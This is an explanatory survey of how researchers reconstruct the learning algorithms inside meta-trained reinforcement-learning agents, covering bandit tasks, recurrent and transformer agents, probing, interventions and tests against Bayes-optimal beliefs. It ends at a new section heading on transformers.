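# Mechanistic analyses of the algorithms inside meta-trained reinforcement learners

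## What is a meta-trained reinforcement learner, and how can its algorithm be studied?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Modern agents are usually neural networks, and they usually learn by changing their weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Such an agent adjusts its weights slightly after each batch of rewards, and it stops learning when the weights stop changing.

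A meta-trained reinforcement learner is an agent that is trained on many related tasks and then has its weights frozen. In a new task, it starts out guessing and improves using only the record of its own actions and rewards. The frozen network must therefore be running some learning procedure. No programmer wrote that procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the agent's behaviour, its internal activations or its weights.

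### The two-armed bandit

The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent has 100 pulls and does not know either probability.

The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. In a maze it would be the agent's position; a bandit has only one state, because pulling a lever changes nothing about the machine. The action is the choice of lever, and the reward is the payout. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the return to expect from each state s under that policy:

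v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two basic problems. Policy evaluation means estimating the value of a given policy, and control means finding the policy with the highest value. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the right lever does so on 30%. A policy that picks at random earns 0.55 per pull on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no limit on pulls, its value is 0.55 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5, which is the number policy evaluation should estimate. Control should find the policy that always pulls left, which has a value of 8.

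The bandit is hard because its payout probabilities are hidden. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the identity of the current task as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. Such an agent needs a belief state, a probability distribution over what is hidden, given everything observed so far. If every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the bandit agent only needs to store four numbers, the wins and losses on each lever. These are a sufficient statistic, meaning they keep everything relevant to the belief. After three wins and one loss on the left, the expected payout there is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), about 0.67. The untried right lever has an expected payout of 0.5, but its true payout probability could still be 0.9, so with 96 pulls left it is worth using a few to find out.

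Several hand-designed algorithms handle the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to the estimated reward of levers with few pulls. Thompson sampling randomly guesses each lever's average reward according to its current beliefs, then pulls the lever with the highest guess. The Gittins index scores each lever by the reward it could bring, taking into account what further pulls might reveal. In the standard discounted problem, pulling the lever with the highest index is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method gets more reward on average over the distribution of tasks.

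### The outer loop and the inner loop

A meta-trained agent learns from a series of bandits, each with new payout probabilities, without being given any of these algorithms. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) formalises this setting as a distribution over tasks, where both what the tasks have in common and what is particular to the current one must be learned. The outer loop is the training that changes the weights across tasks, and the inner loop is the learning within one task. In some methods the inner loop changes weights too. MAML, for example, looks for starting weights that need only a few more training steps on a new task. In the agents discussed here, the inner loop changes only activations.

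Two groups published the recurrent form of the idea in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as two functions with fixed weights:

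sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)  and  yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, s the hidden state and y the output, which for a bandit is a probability for each lever. At the start of a task the hidden state has a standard initial value. Suppose the agent pulls the left lever and wins. On the next step its input contains "left" and "1", and g computes a new hidden state from this input and the old hidden state. If the pull had lost, the input would have contained "left" and "0", and both the new hidden state and the probabilities for the next pull would have been different. The hidden state therefore carries information about earlier pulls and their outcomes, while the weights determine how it changes. If the outer loop has produced weights with which g keeps something like a tally of wins and losses, and f gives a higher probability to the lever with the better tally, then the network learns the bandit without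 changing its weights.

The outer loop favours such weights because it scores the agent on a whole task. Duan and colleagues maximised the total reward over all episodes, or runs, of the same task, and kept the hidden state from one episode to the next, clearing it only when the task changed. Later pulls then make up for the reward lost on an early pull that reveals the better lever.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. Its regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better lever, was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB but higher than that of the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. Another experiment used eleven levers. One paid little, but the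 size of its payout indicated which other lever paid 5. The trained agent pulled this informative lever first, although its expected payout was 0.55 and that of any other lever was 1.4, and then pulled the best lever.

The algorithm that the outer loop finds depends on the training tasks. Agents trained on bandits with two linked levers, where one gives a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, did better on linked levers than agents trained on independent levers, but worse on independent levers.

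### Transformers and the context

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives the record of the task so far, its context, as a sequence of vectors (tokens), so it need not carry a hidden state forward. It processes the tokens in layers. In an attention layer, each token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more the other's value contributes to the first token's output. A token that stands for the present decision can therefore collect the levers and payouts of earlier pulls. After each pull, the record grows by one entry and the network makes another forward pass with the same weights. Theorists often study linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally scales the matches, because this makes proofs tractable.

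To use its record well, a network needs both a suitable architecture and training on tasks whose best actions differ. If the left lever is better in half of the training tasks and the right lever in the other half, no fixed preference stored in the weights can beat chance, and the training error falls only if the layers use the payouts in the context. The result is called in-context reinforcement learning. Its outward sign is that performance rises as the context grows, which Moeini and colleagues call in-context improvement.

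### Three ways to train such an agent

The 2016 agents came from reinforcement pretraining, in which the outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the only training signal is how much reward the network earned. That signal can be weak. With 5 levers and 100 pulls, the agents of Duan and colleagues averaged 78.7 points, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. But with 50 levers and 500 pulls, they averaged only 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, it matched Gittins, which shows that the network could implement a better algorithm than the one it had learned from reward alone.

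In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a network to copy a learning algorithm. They first ran a conventional learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks and saved each learning history in full. They then trained a transformer to predict every next action in those histories from what came before. The loss is the negative log-probability of the action that the source algorithm took. Because the source algorithm keeps improving, a network that predicts it well must choose slightly better actions than those in its context. The context must span several episodes, since a single episode may show no progress. Training on recordings of experts, which contain no progress, gave poor results on bandits.

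The distilled transformer needed less data to learn a new task than the algorithm it had imitated, so it was not an exact copy. In one test with ten levers, the odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered levers were better 95% of the time afterwards. The distilled agent performed better after this reversal than an RL² agent did.

Decision pretraining, from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), does not use learning histories. Each training example contains a set of past interactions with a task, a query state, and the optimal action in that state, which the experimenters know because they built the task. The transformer learns to predict the action from the interactions and the query state. In use, the set of interactions starts empty; the agent samples an action from its predicted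 probabilities, adds the outcome to the set and repeats. No training example rewards exploration, yet on five-armed bandits the agent explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. When there is too little data to identify the best lever, the predicted probabilities are spread over several levers, so the agent tries several as it samples. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as one case of a general scheme in which one algorithm collects the interactions and an "expert" algorithm supplies the actions to predict.

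These differences affect what counts as a discovery. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network that has learned to imitate a learning algorithm can be expected to act like one. Under reinforcement pretraining, the network can compute anything that produces high rewards or accurate value estimates, so if a recognisable textbook algorithm appears, the outer loop found it without being trained to imitate it. Decision pretraining falls between the two, since its labels specify the right action but not how to work it out from experience.

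Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as any policy that depends on a sufficiently long history, so all of these agents contain a learning algorithm in this weak sense. It is harder to show that a network implements a specific algorithm, such as Thompson sampling or a tally of wins. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that any body of evidence leaves an equivalence class, a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Evidence about meta-trained agents comes in four grades, and each grade leaves a different equivalence class.

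### Matching behaviour

The easiest way to test whether an agent runs algorithm X is to give the agent and a program that runs X the same tasks, then compare their choices or regret. This can quickly rule X out, but it is much worse at confirming X, because different algorithms can make identical choices.

Alver and Precup studied a bandit in which one lever always gives a point and the other never does. Their recurrent agent averaged 9.5 points over ten pulls: half a point on the first pull, when it had to guess, and nine on the rest. They then trained a second agent, clearing its hidden state after every pull and telling it from the second pull onward which task it was in. The two agents performed alike, and Alver and Precup concluded that the first agent's hidden state acts as a belief about the task. That may well be right, but an agent could also average 9.5 without using probabilities,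 by repeating a lever that gave a point and switching away from one that didn't.

The two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learning, raises the same difficulty. The agent first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own usual place 75% of the time and to the other place otherwise, and one place is much richer in reward. Suppose a choice leads to the unusual place and a reward follows. A model-free learner, which only strengthens whatever preceded reward, repeats the choice. A model-based learner, which looks ahead using a model of the environment, switches to the option that usually leads to that place. The agent of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues switched, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm. They cautioned that this pattern has other possible explanations. An agent that only infers which place is rich, and has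 a fixed habit for each case, would also switch.

Early agents may have improved with experience by doing little more than recognising which training task a new one resembled and then replaying a suitable policy. Moeini and colleagues report this hypothesis, which would explain the agents' poor results on tasks unlike those in training.

### Decoding the variables

If the network runs X, then the quantities X works with should be somewhere in its activations. Researchers usually look for them with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. For the bandit, they would record the 48 hidden units over many tasks, fit a weighted sum that predicts the number of wins on the left lever, and test it on new tasks. A powerful probe could do the computation itself, so the probe has to be weak or checked against a baseline. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025),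 in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes with only 160 parameters on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They also trained matching probes on the raw picture of the board. These were far worse at predicting the agent's future moves, so the network had evidently done much of the computation.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with language networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with up to about 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and did hardly better on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much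 of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started from random ones instead, accuracy dropped to 60–63%, still above chance.

Mikulik and colleagues fitted a flexible map between the hidden states of their meta-trained recurrent agents and the states of a Bayes-optimal agent. On bandit tasks, the states often matched about as closely before training as after it. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large untrained network sends almost every history to a different hidden state, so a flexible enough map can recover a tally that the network never computed. Analyses that fit such maps therefore need an untrained network for comparison.

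A probe's failure to decode a quantity also proves little about whether the network represents it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes, so a network can represent a quantity in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly.

### Intervening on the variables

To test whether the network uses a quantity, researchers change it and observe the agent's behaviour. In the bandit, they could shift the hidden state along the probe's direction for "wins on the right lever". If the network runs X, the agent should pull the right lever more often, by about as much as X would after the equivalent number of extra wins. Related methods are ablation, which removes a component, and patching, which copies in activations from another run. In a transformer, attention ablation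 cuts chosen links, such as those that let the current decision draw on the tokens that record payouts.

These experiments identify causes, but often not specifically enough to support the claim. A hidden state patched in from a run where the right lever did well also carries the last action, the number of pulls so far and everything else that differed between the runs, and any of these might change the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found this problem in language models that explain their own answers. Patches visibly changed the explanations, and decoding recovered a planted cue almost perfectly, but neither result held up after controlling for effects unrelated to the cue. Ablation results are also hard to interpret, because damaging part of a network may hurt its performance whatever that part does.

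An intervention also provides evidence only about the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes the refusals, this shows only that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested. Those activations may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not occur on new kinds of prompt. They cite components that ablation identified on one set of inputs but that proved brittle on another.

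### Reading the weights

The most demanding test compares the trained weights with weights that provably carry out X. If the two agree, the network's computation is known for every input, including untested ones. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) did this for policy evaluation in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They derived weights that make a linear-attention transformer perform temporal-difference learning, which corrects a value estimate using the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. They then trained such transformers on randomly generated tasks, and the weights converged to the derived ones, although the same architecture can also carry out other methods.

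A proof that some setting of a transformer's weights implements X meets only half of this test, because training may never produce that setting. Such proofs are sometimes mistaken for the full test. *Transformers as Decision Makers* constructs weights for several well-known algorithms, but Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that the constructions are overly complicated and that no one has shown a network can learn them. The full test has worked on networks simple enough to write out as a short formula, but a result about linear attention may not hold for standard attention.

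For larger agents, researchers must therefore rely on probes and interventions, and decide which algorithms to look for. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined a three-layer transformer that had learned to find rewards in mazes through decision pretraining. They looked for standard model-free and model-based methods and found that the transformer used neither.

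## Do recurrent agents track Bayes-optimal beliefs about their task?

A mathematical argument shows that an agent that earns as much reward as possible across a distribution of tasks must act as if it kept a belief about the current task and revised it by Bayes' rule. Belief updating is therefore the natural algorithm to look for in recurrent agents. On tasks simple enough to check, trained recurrent agents choose almost exactly as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Their hidden states contain the information in the belief, but usually much else as well, and few experiments have tested which of this information drives the agents' choices.

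### Why training on many tasks favours Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, start from the way training produces its data. The training program draws a task θ from a distribution P(θ). The network then works through the task and leaves a trajectory τ, the full record of what it did and observed. Let π be the network's strategy and ℓ(π; τ) its loss on that trajectory, for example the total reward with a minus sign. The expected loss is

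E[ℓ] = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ)

This is the standard objective of Bayesian decision theory, with P(θ) as the prior belief about the task. For most families of tasks nobody can compute the sum. Training instead samples N tasks and averages the losses:

E[ℓ] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(π; τ⁽ⁿ⁾)

This average is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approaches the true sum as N grows. A network that minimises its average loss over enough sampled tasks therefore also minimises the Bayesian objective, which makes its strategy Bayes-optimal by definition.

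Because the network never receives θ, it has to learn a single function of the history that does best on average over all the tasks that could have produced that history. It cannot store a separate strategy for each task and look up the right one.

A network trained to predict coin flips can match Bayes' rule without explicitly calculating it, by fitting the frequencies in its training data. Suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, coins that favour heads are overrepresented, and the next flip is heads in 60% of cases. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, the best prediction is therefore 0.6. Bayes' rule also gives 3/5, since the probability of another head after n heads in t flips is (n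 + 1) / (t + 2).

Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the network's own choices determine what data it sees and nobody supplies the right choices. Training must improve the policy while fitting the data that the policy produces. In one scheme that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the total future reward of each action, starts out acting almost at random, and gradually shifts towards the action with the highest estimate. If training instead uses labels from experts who know the task, the same reasoning implies that the network will learn Thompson sampling, which is not Bayes-optimal in general. Researchers have tested that prediction mainly on transformers.

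### An example with two pulls

A bandit with two pulls is small enough to solve by hand. The left lever pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The right lever's payout probability is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

An agent that pulls the left lever twice earns 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 on average. An agent that tries the right lever first expects 0.5 from that pull. If it wins, the expected payout of the right lever rises to 2/3 and the agent should pull it again. If it loses, the expected payout falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch to the left lever. The total is

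0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Pulling the right lever first is therefore Bayes-optimal, even though that pull has a lower expected payout, because the agent can use the result to choose its second pull. Once the known lever's expected payout exceeds 5/9 (about 0.556), this information no longer makes up for the lower payout of the first pull.

An outer loop that scores only total reward will favour exploration here without any bonus for exploring, but the training signal can be weak. A single bandit returns 0, 1 or 2, and the exploring policy earns only about 0.0083 more per bandit on average than the other policy. Someone comparing their average rewards would need to sample about 60,000 bandits for each policy before the difference reached twice its standard error. A training run that ends early could easily settle on the left lever.

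In this example the agent needs to remember only whether the first pull won. In longer bandits the counts of wins and losses on each lever are enough, because their order does not affect the belief. If a lever pays with probability θ, the probability of any particular series of w wins and l losses is

θ^w (1 − θ)^l

With a uniform prior, the belief after the series is proportional to this expression, which does not depend on the order of the results. Two histories with the same counts therefore lead to the same belief and the same best choice. The counts also add up to the number of pulls so far, so they determine how many remain. After 20 pulls of a two-lever bandit, there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

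### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the network has reached the minimum of the training objective, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal strategy, and its memory must have room for the situations that the strategy distinguishes. In the bandit, counts reduce trillions of histories to a manageable number of situations. If no two histories were equivalent, the number of situations to learn would grow exponentially with the length of the task.

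Mikulik and colleagues tested the effect of limited memory by replacing the recurrent layer with a network that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. On some tasks, performance almost recovered when the window covered the whole episode, but on others it levelled off below that of the recurrent network.

Even a network with enough capacity may not reach the minimum, since the outer loop can stall at a worse solution. Reaching the minimum also determines what the network does only on histories that occur in training. Training does not penalise mistakes on other histories, so the argument does not cover unfamiliar tasks or sequences longer than those in training. Alver and Precup explain several reported failures in this way. One recurrent agent trained to make a simulated ant robot run forwards could not make it run backwards. Running backwards was not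 among its training tasks, so training had not prepared it to recognise that task. Recurrent agents also do badly when rewards are rare, and Alver and Precup point out that without rewards the agent has little evidence from which to identify the task.

A Bayes-optimal agent's memory must contain a sufficient statistic, but the objective doesn't require the smallest one. A network that remembered the order of wins and losses as well as their number would earn just as much reward. Ortega and colleagues trained a predictor with 20 recurrent units on sequences of ten coin flips and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. But they warned that trained networks often store more than the minimum, and that networks trained from different starting weights can work differently inside.

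### Comparing a network with a Bayes-optimal agent

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks, each with 20 steps and a computable Bayes-optimal solution. In ten prediction tasks, the network had to give probabilities for the next observation, which came from a coin, a three-sided die, an exponential distribution or a Gaussian distribution. The other four tasks were two-lever bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. In these, the comparison agent always pulled the lever with the higher Gittins index.

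Each network had a layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a common recurrent design whose gates control what the layer keeps and discards. The layer had 32 units for prediction tasks and 256 for bandit tasks. For every task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks, each starting from different random weights. The prediction networks learned from the log-probability loss and the bandit networks from reward.

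On prediction tasks, the researchers measured how far the trained network's probabilities differed from the Bayes-optimal agent's at each step. On bandit tasks, they compared the rewards earned, since several policies can be equally good. After training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents, and they still matched in tests of 30 steps, ten more than in training. The ten networks trained on each task behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on the same optimal behaviour, as the theory predicts.

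Since different algorithms can produce the same choices, Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal workings, using a method from theoretical computer science. A recurrent network with frozen weights is a state machine: the current state and the next input determine an output and a new state. A Bayes-optimal bandit player is also a state machine, whose states are sets of counts. A machine M simulates a machine N if some function φ translates every state of N into a state of M so that two conditions hold:

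- **Transitions.** If an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- **Outputs.** Given the same input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) produce the same output.

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

Two coin predictors show why both directions matter. One stores the number of heads and tails, the other stores the whole sequence, and both make the same predictions. The counting machine simulates the sequence machine, because φ can translate every sequence into its counts. But the sequence machine doesn't simulate the counting machine, because the counting machine is in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads, and φ can translate that state into only one state of the sequence machine. The sequence machine is in a different state after each of the two sequences, so the translation is wrong for at least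 one of them.

Neural networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues measured approximate simulation. They first reduced the network's state, which had 64 numbers in prediction tasks and 512 in bandits, to the directions in which it varied most, keeping as many as the optimal agent's state has variables. Then they trained a small neural network as φ on 500 episodes and tested it on 500 others. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the translated states and the real ones. To measure the output dissimilarity, they put the translated state into the other machine and compared the resulting output with the original output. Both agents received the same inputs, which in the bandits were the trained network's actions and rewards.

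### Why simulation works better in one direction

The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks with almost negligible differences in both states and outputs. But the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately. When a translated Bayes-optimal state replaced the network's own, the output was often noticeably wrong.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to sufficient statistics that are not minimal. For a Bayes-optimal coin predictor, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state. A trained network may represent them differently, as the sequence machine does, in which case no translation from counts to network states can be exact. The way they built the replacement states may also have contributed. The translation set only the few main directions, and they fixed all the others at their average values. In the trained bandit networks,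 the main directions accounted for 90–97% of the variation in the state, but the small remainder could still affect the output.

The successful direction doesn't show how the network makes its choices or what else it stores, because any network that behaves optimally and preserves the counts somewhere in its state will pass. The function φ extracts the counts, the counts update correctly because they depend only on the history, and the outputs agree because both agents are optimal. The reverse direction tests whether the counts alone are enough to produce the network's choices, and its results were mixed. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that their results confirm computational equivalence, but their own definition requires success in both directions.

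A flexible map can recover the counts even from an untrained network, and this reservoir effect further weakens the evidence from the successful direction. For the bandits, a low state dissimilarity alone is hardly any evidence that training produced a belief. The outputs are better evidence, because an untrained network has no useful rule for turning its state into a choice.

### The recurrent layer as a state estimator

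Alver and Precup proposed a specific division of labour inside the agent. The recurrent layer acts as a state estimator, which keeps the belief up to date, and the layer above it acts as a policy, which turns the belief into an action. If b(s) is the current belief that the hidden state is s, then after an action a, an observation o and a reward r the new belief is

b′(s′) = η Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) P(o | s′, a) P(r | s, a, s′) b(s)

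The three probabilities describe how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it gets, and η rescales the beliefs so they add up to 1. Suppose one lever of a bandit pays 80% of the time and the other 30%, and each lever is equally likely to be the better one. If the agent pulls left and wins, the belief that left is better becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), about 0.73.

Alver and Precup also tested the proposal in a corridor with a goal hidden at one end. The agent searched for the goal in the first of two episodes and walked straight to it in the second. As in the bandit with one sure lever, a comparison agent that was told the task instead of remembering it did equally well. Both agents needed 15.5 steps on average across 20 training runs.

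Here too, a single informative result reveals the task, so the agent has to carry only one bit from one episode to the next. Both experiments compare behaviour without decoding or editing the hidden state, and they cannot distinguish a graded belief, such as a probability of 0.73, from a record of where the reward was.

### Belief-like states from predicting reward

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) looked directly for graded beliefs. They trained recurrent networks with 50 units to predict value by temporal-difference learning, without training them to estimate hidden states. The tasks imitated experiments on mice. An odour signalled a reward that arrived 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one version 10% of trials had no reward. In that version, the longer the wait after an odour, the more likely that no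 reward is coming. A Bayesian observer tracks this with a belief over 25 hidden states, which represent the phase of the trial and the time elapsed.

Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear map from the networks' activations to the beliefs and tested it on new trials. In the version where every trial had a reward, the map explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs after training, compared with 38% before. In the version with omitted rewards, it explained 67%, compared with 41% before. The networks evidently picked up information about the 25 beliefs while learning to output only one number, the expected future reward.

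Even networks with only two units predicted value accurately, although their activations resembled beliefs much less than those of larger networks. Accurate value estimates therefore do not prove that a network holds the full belief, and a larger network may represent more of the belief than its task requires.

The reservoir effect also complicates the decoding results. Hennig and colleagues froze the recurrent weights of some networks at random values and trained only the final readout. With suitably scaled random weights, these networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear map could recover beliefs from their activity too. The two kinds of network differed in how their activity changed over time. After an odour, the Bayesian belief returns to its resting state once the latest possible reward time has passed, about 15 steps later. After a reward it returns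 sooner, because the shortest pause before the next odour is 10 steps. Every fully trained 50-unit network also took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward. The best random networks took about 200 steps after either. Comparing these dynamics distinguished learned beliefs from accidental ones better than decoding did.

Another of Hennig and colleagues' tasks is closer to meta-learning. The reward was small or large for five trials at a time, and the network had to infer from recent rewards which kind of block it was in. Between trials, a trained network's activity settled in a different region for each kind of block. But none of the networks chose actions, so the tasks did not involve exploration. Hennig and colleagues also decoded and tracked the hidden states without altering them.

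### Does reward training produce compact beliefs?

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on harder tasks, including a bandit whose levers switched between good and bad periods. Counts are not enough for this task, because old results become less relevant and the belief changes even without new evidence. For example, if a lever is good with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 at each step, then after one step without a pull it is good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

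Another was the Tiger task, in which the agent chooses between two doors. Opening the door with the treasure gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and an unreliable report of where the tiger is. If reports are right 80% of the time, acting on a single report gives an average reward of −12. Two reports that agree are right about 94% of the time, and opening the other door then gives an average reward of about 3.5. A good policy therefore depends on how strong the evidence is, which makes the task a better test of graded beliefs than the corridor. In a harder version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.

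Kuo and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units. The standard agent learned everything from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network learned from reward to choose actions using the bottleneck's output. The predictive agent's training also penalized unnecessary changes in the bottleneck's estimate from one step to the next.

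Both agents came close to the optimal reward on most tasks, but their internal states differed. The table gives the state dissimilarities for five of the tasks, multiplied by 100, with lower numbers meaning a closer match. The first column of numbers shows how well a map can recover the belief from the standard agent's recurrent layer. The other columns show how well a map can reconstruct the agent's activations from the belief alone, which is possible only if the layer contains little besides the belief.

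| Task | Standard recurrent layer to belief | Belief to standard recurrent layer | Belief to standard bottleneck | Belief to predictive bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lever bandit | 1.19 | 11.43 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Tiger, reports 80% reliable | 0.03 | 24.95 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, reports 70% reliable | 0.03 | 35.44 | 7.10 | 2.30 |
| Bandit with an informative lever | 0.51 | 53.72 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
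| Cart with a hidden goal | 0.64 | 36.02 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The first two columns of numbers show the same asymmetry that Mikulik and colleagues found. The recurrent layer contains enough information to recover the belief, but the belief contains far too little to reconstruct the layer. A narrow bottleneck layer reduces this excess information on some tasks, and predictive training reduces it further on all five. In the predictive agent, only the bottleneck was compact; the agent's recurrent layer scored 21.37 on the two-lever bandit, worse than the standard agent's.

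Kuo and colleagues also used a stricter test than the earlier one by comparing states along the Bayes-optimal agent's histories instead of the network's own. Untrained recurrent layers again scored well when the map ran from the network to the belief, which the researchers take as further evidence that decoding alone is not enough.

The standard agent also fell short in reward on two tasks. One was the moving tiger with 70% reliable reports. The other was a six-pull bandit in which a low-reward lever reveals the best one. This bandit resembles the eleven-lever one that the agent of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had solved, but Kuo and colleagues say their version is harder because the agent gets no structured feedback beyond the reward. The standard agent learned to pull the informative lever first but did not use the result consistently.

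The predictive agent also did better in new conditions. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving tiger task with 70% reliable reports, then tested them with 80% reliable ones. The predictive agent scored −15.9 and the standard agent −25.6. They suggest that compact beliefs carry over better to related tasks. This is plausible, but predictive training may change the agent in other ways, and the experiment did not vary compactness by itself. They also found that training the recurrent layer on the reward signal as well did not further improve its match to Bayesian beliefs. The compact representation seems to come from learning to predict, which the reward objective of an ordinary meta-trained agent does not directly require.

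### Experiments that change the hidden state

In their simulation tests, Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues made a limited intervention by putting a translated state into the network and measuring how the network behaved. They replaced the whole state, so a good result shows that the translated state is adequate but doesn't isolate which part of it matters.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games, keeping the hidden state from one episode to the next, and changed selected parts of that state. The mazes were 10 × 10 grids with random obstacles, and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 area around it. Once an agent had found a good route, it repeated the route in every later episode, and its hidden state settled into a closed loop. After a small disturbance, the state returned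 to the loop. Randomly initialised networks did not show this stability.

Similar routes had similar loops. Li and colleagues found ten directions in the hidden state that varied together with features of the route, with correlations above 0.7. In a random network forced to take the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third direction. They then took hidden states from the loop for the best route and implanted them in an agent at the start of the task. When they kept only the best-matched directions and randomised the rest, the agent skipped exploration and took the best route at once, and the typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to about 50. The advantage disappeared when they randomised only the best-matched directions.

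This is good evidence that the agent uses information about the current task held in a small part of its state, but it does not show that the information is a Bayesian belief. The implanted state could specify a route without any probabilities, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with a belief over possible mazes. They also focus on agents that have already settled on a route, and leave the path from the initial state to the loop for future work. A belief is easiest to distinguish from a stored route during that earlier period, while several mazes are still possible.

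A belief about hidden states also determines what a model should predict next, so an intervention on the belief might have an effect only because it changes that prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in language models. The experimenters shifted activations towards a chosen belief and checked whether the later layers and the output changed to match. To separate the two explanations, they also shifted the belief in a direction that leaves the next prediction unchanged, and this still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

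A bandit offers a simple version of the same test. A lever has an expected payout of 0.5 after one win and one loss, and also after ten wins and ten losses. With many pulls left, a Bayes-optimal agent has more reason to try the lever in the first case, because its true payout is less certain. An experimenter could shift a trained agent's hidden state from the first case towards the second while holding the expected payout fixed. If the agent then explored the lever less, by about as much as a Bayes-optimal agent would, its choices would depend on uncertainty as well as expected payout. None of these studies of recurrent agents tried this intervention.

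## Do transformers that learn in context behave as Bayesian posterior samplers?

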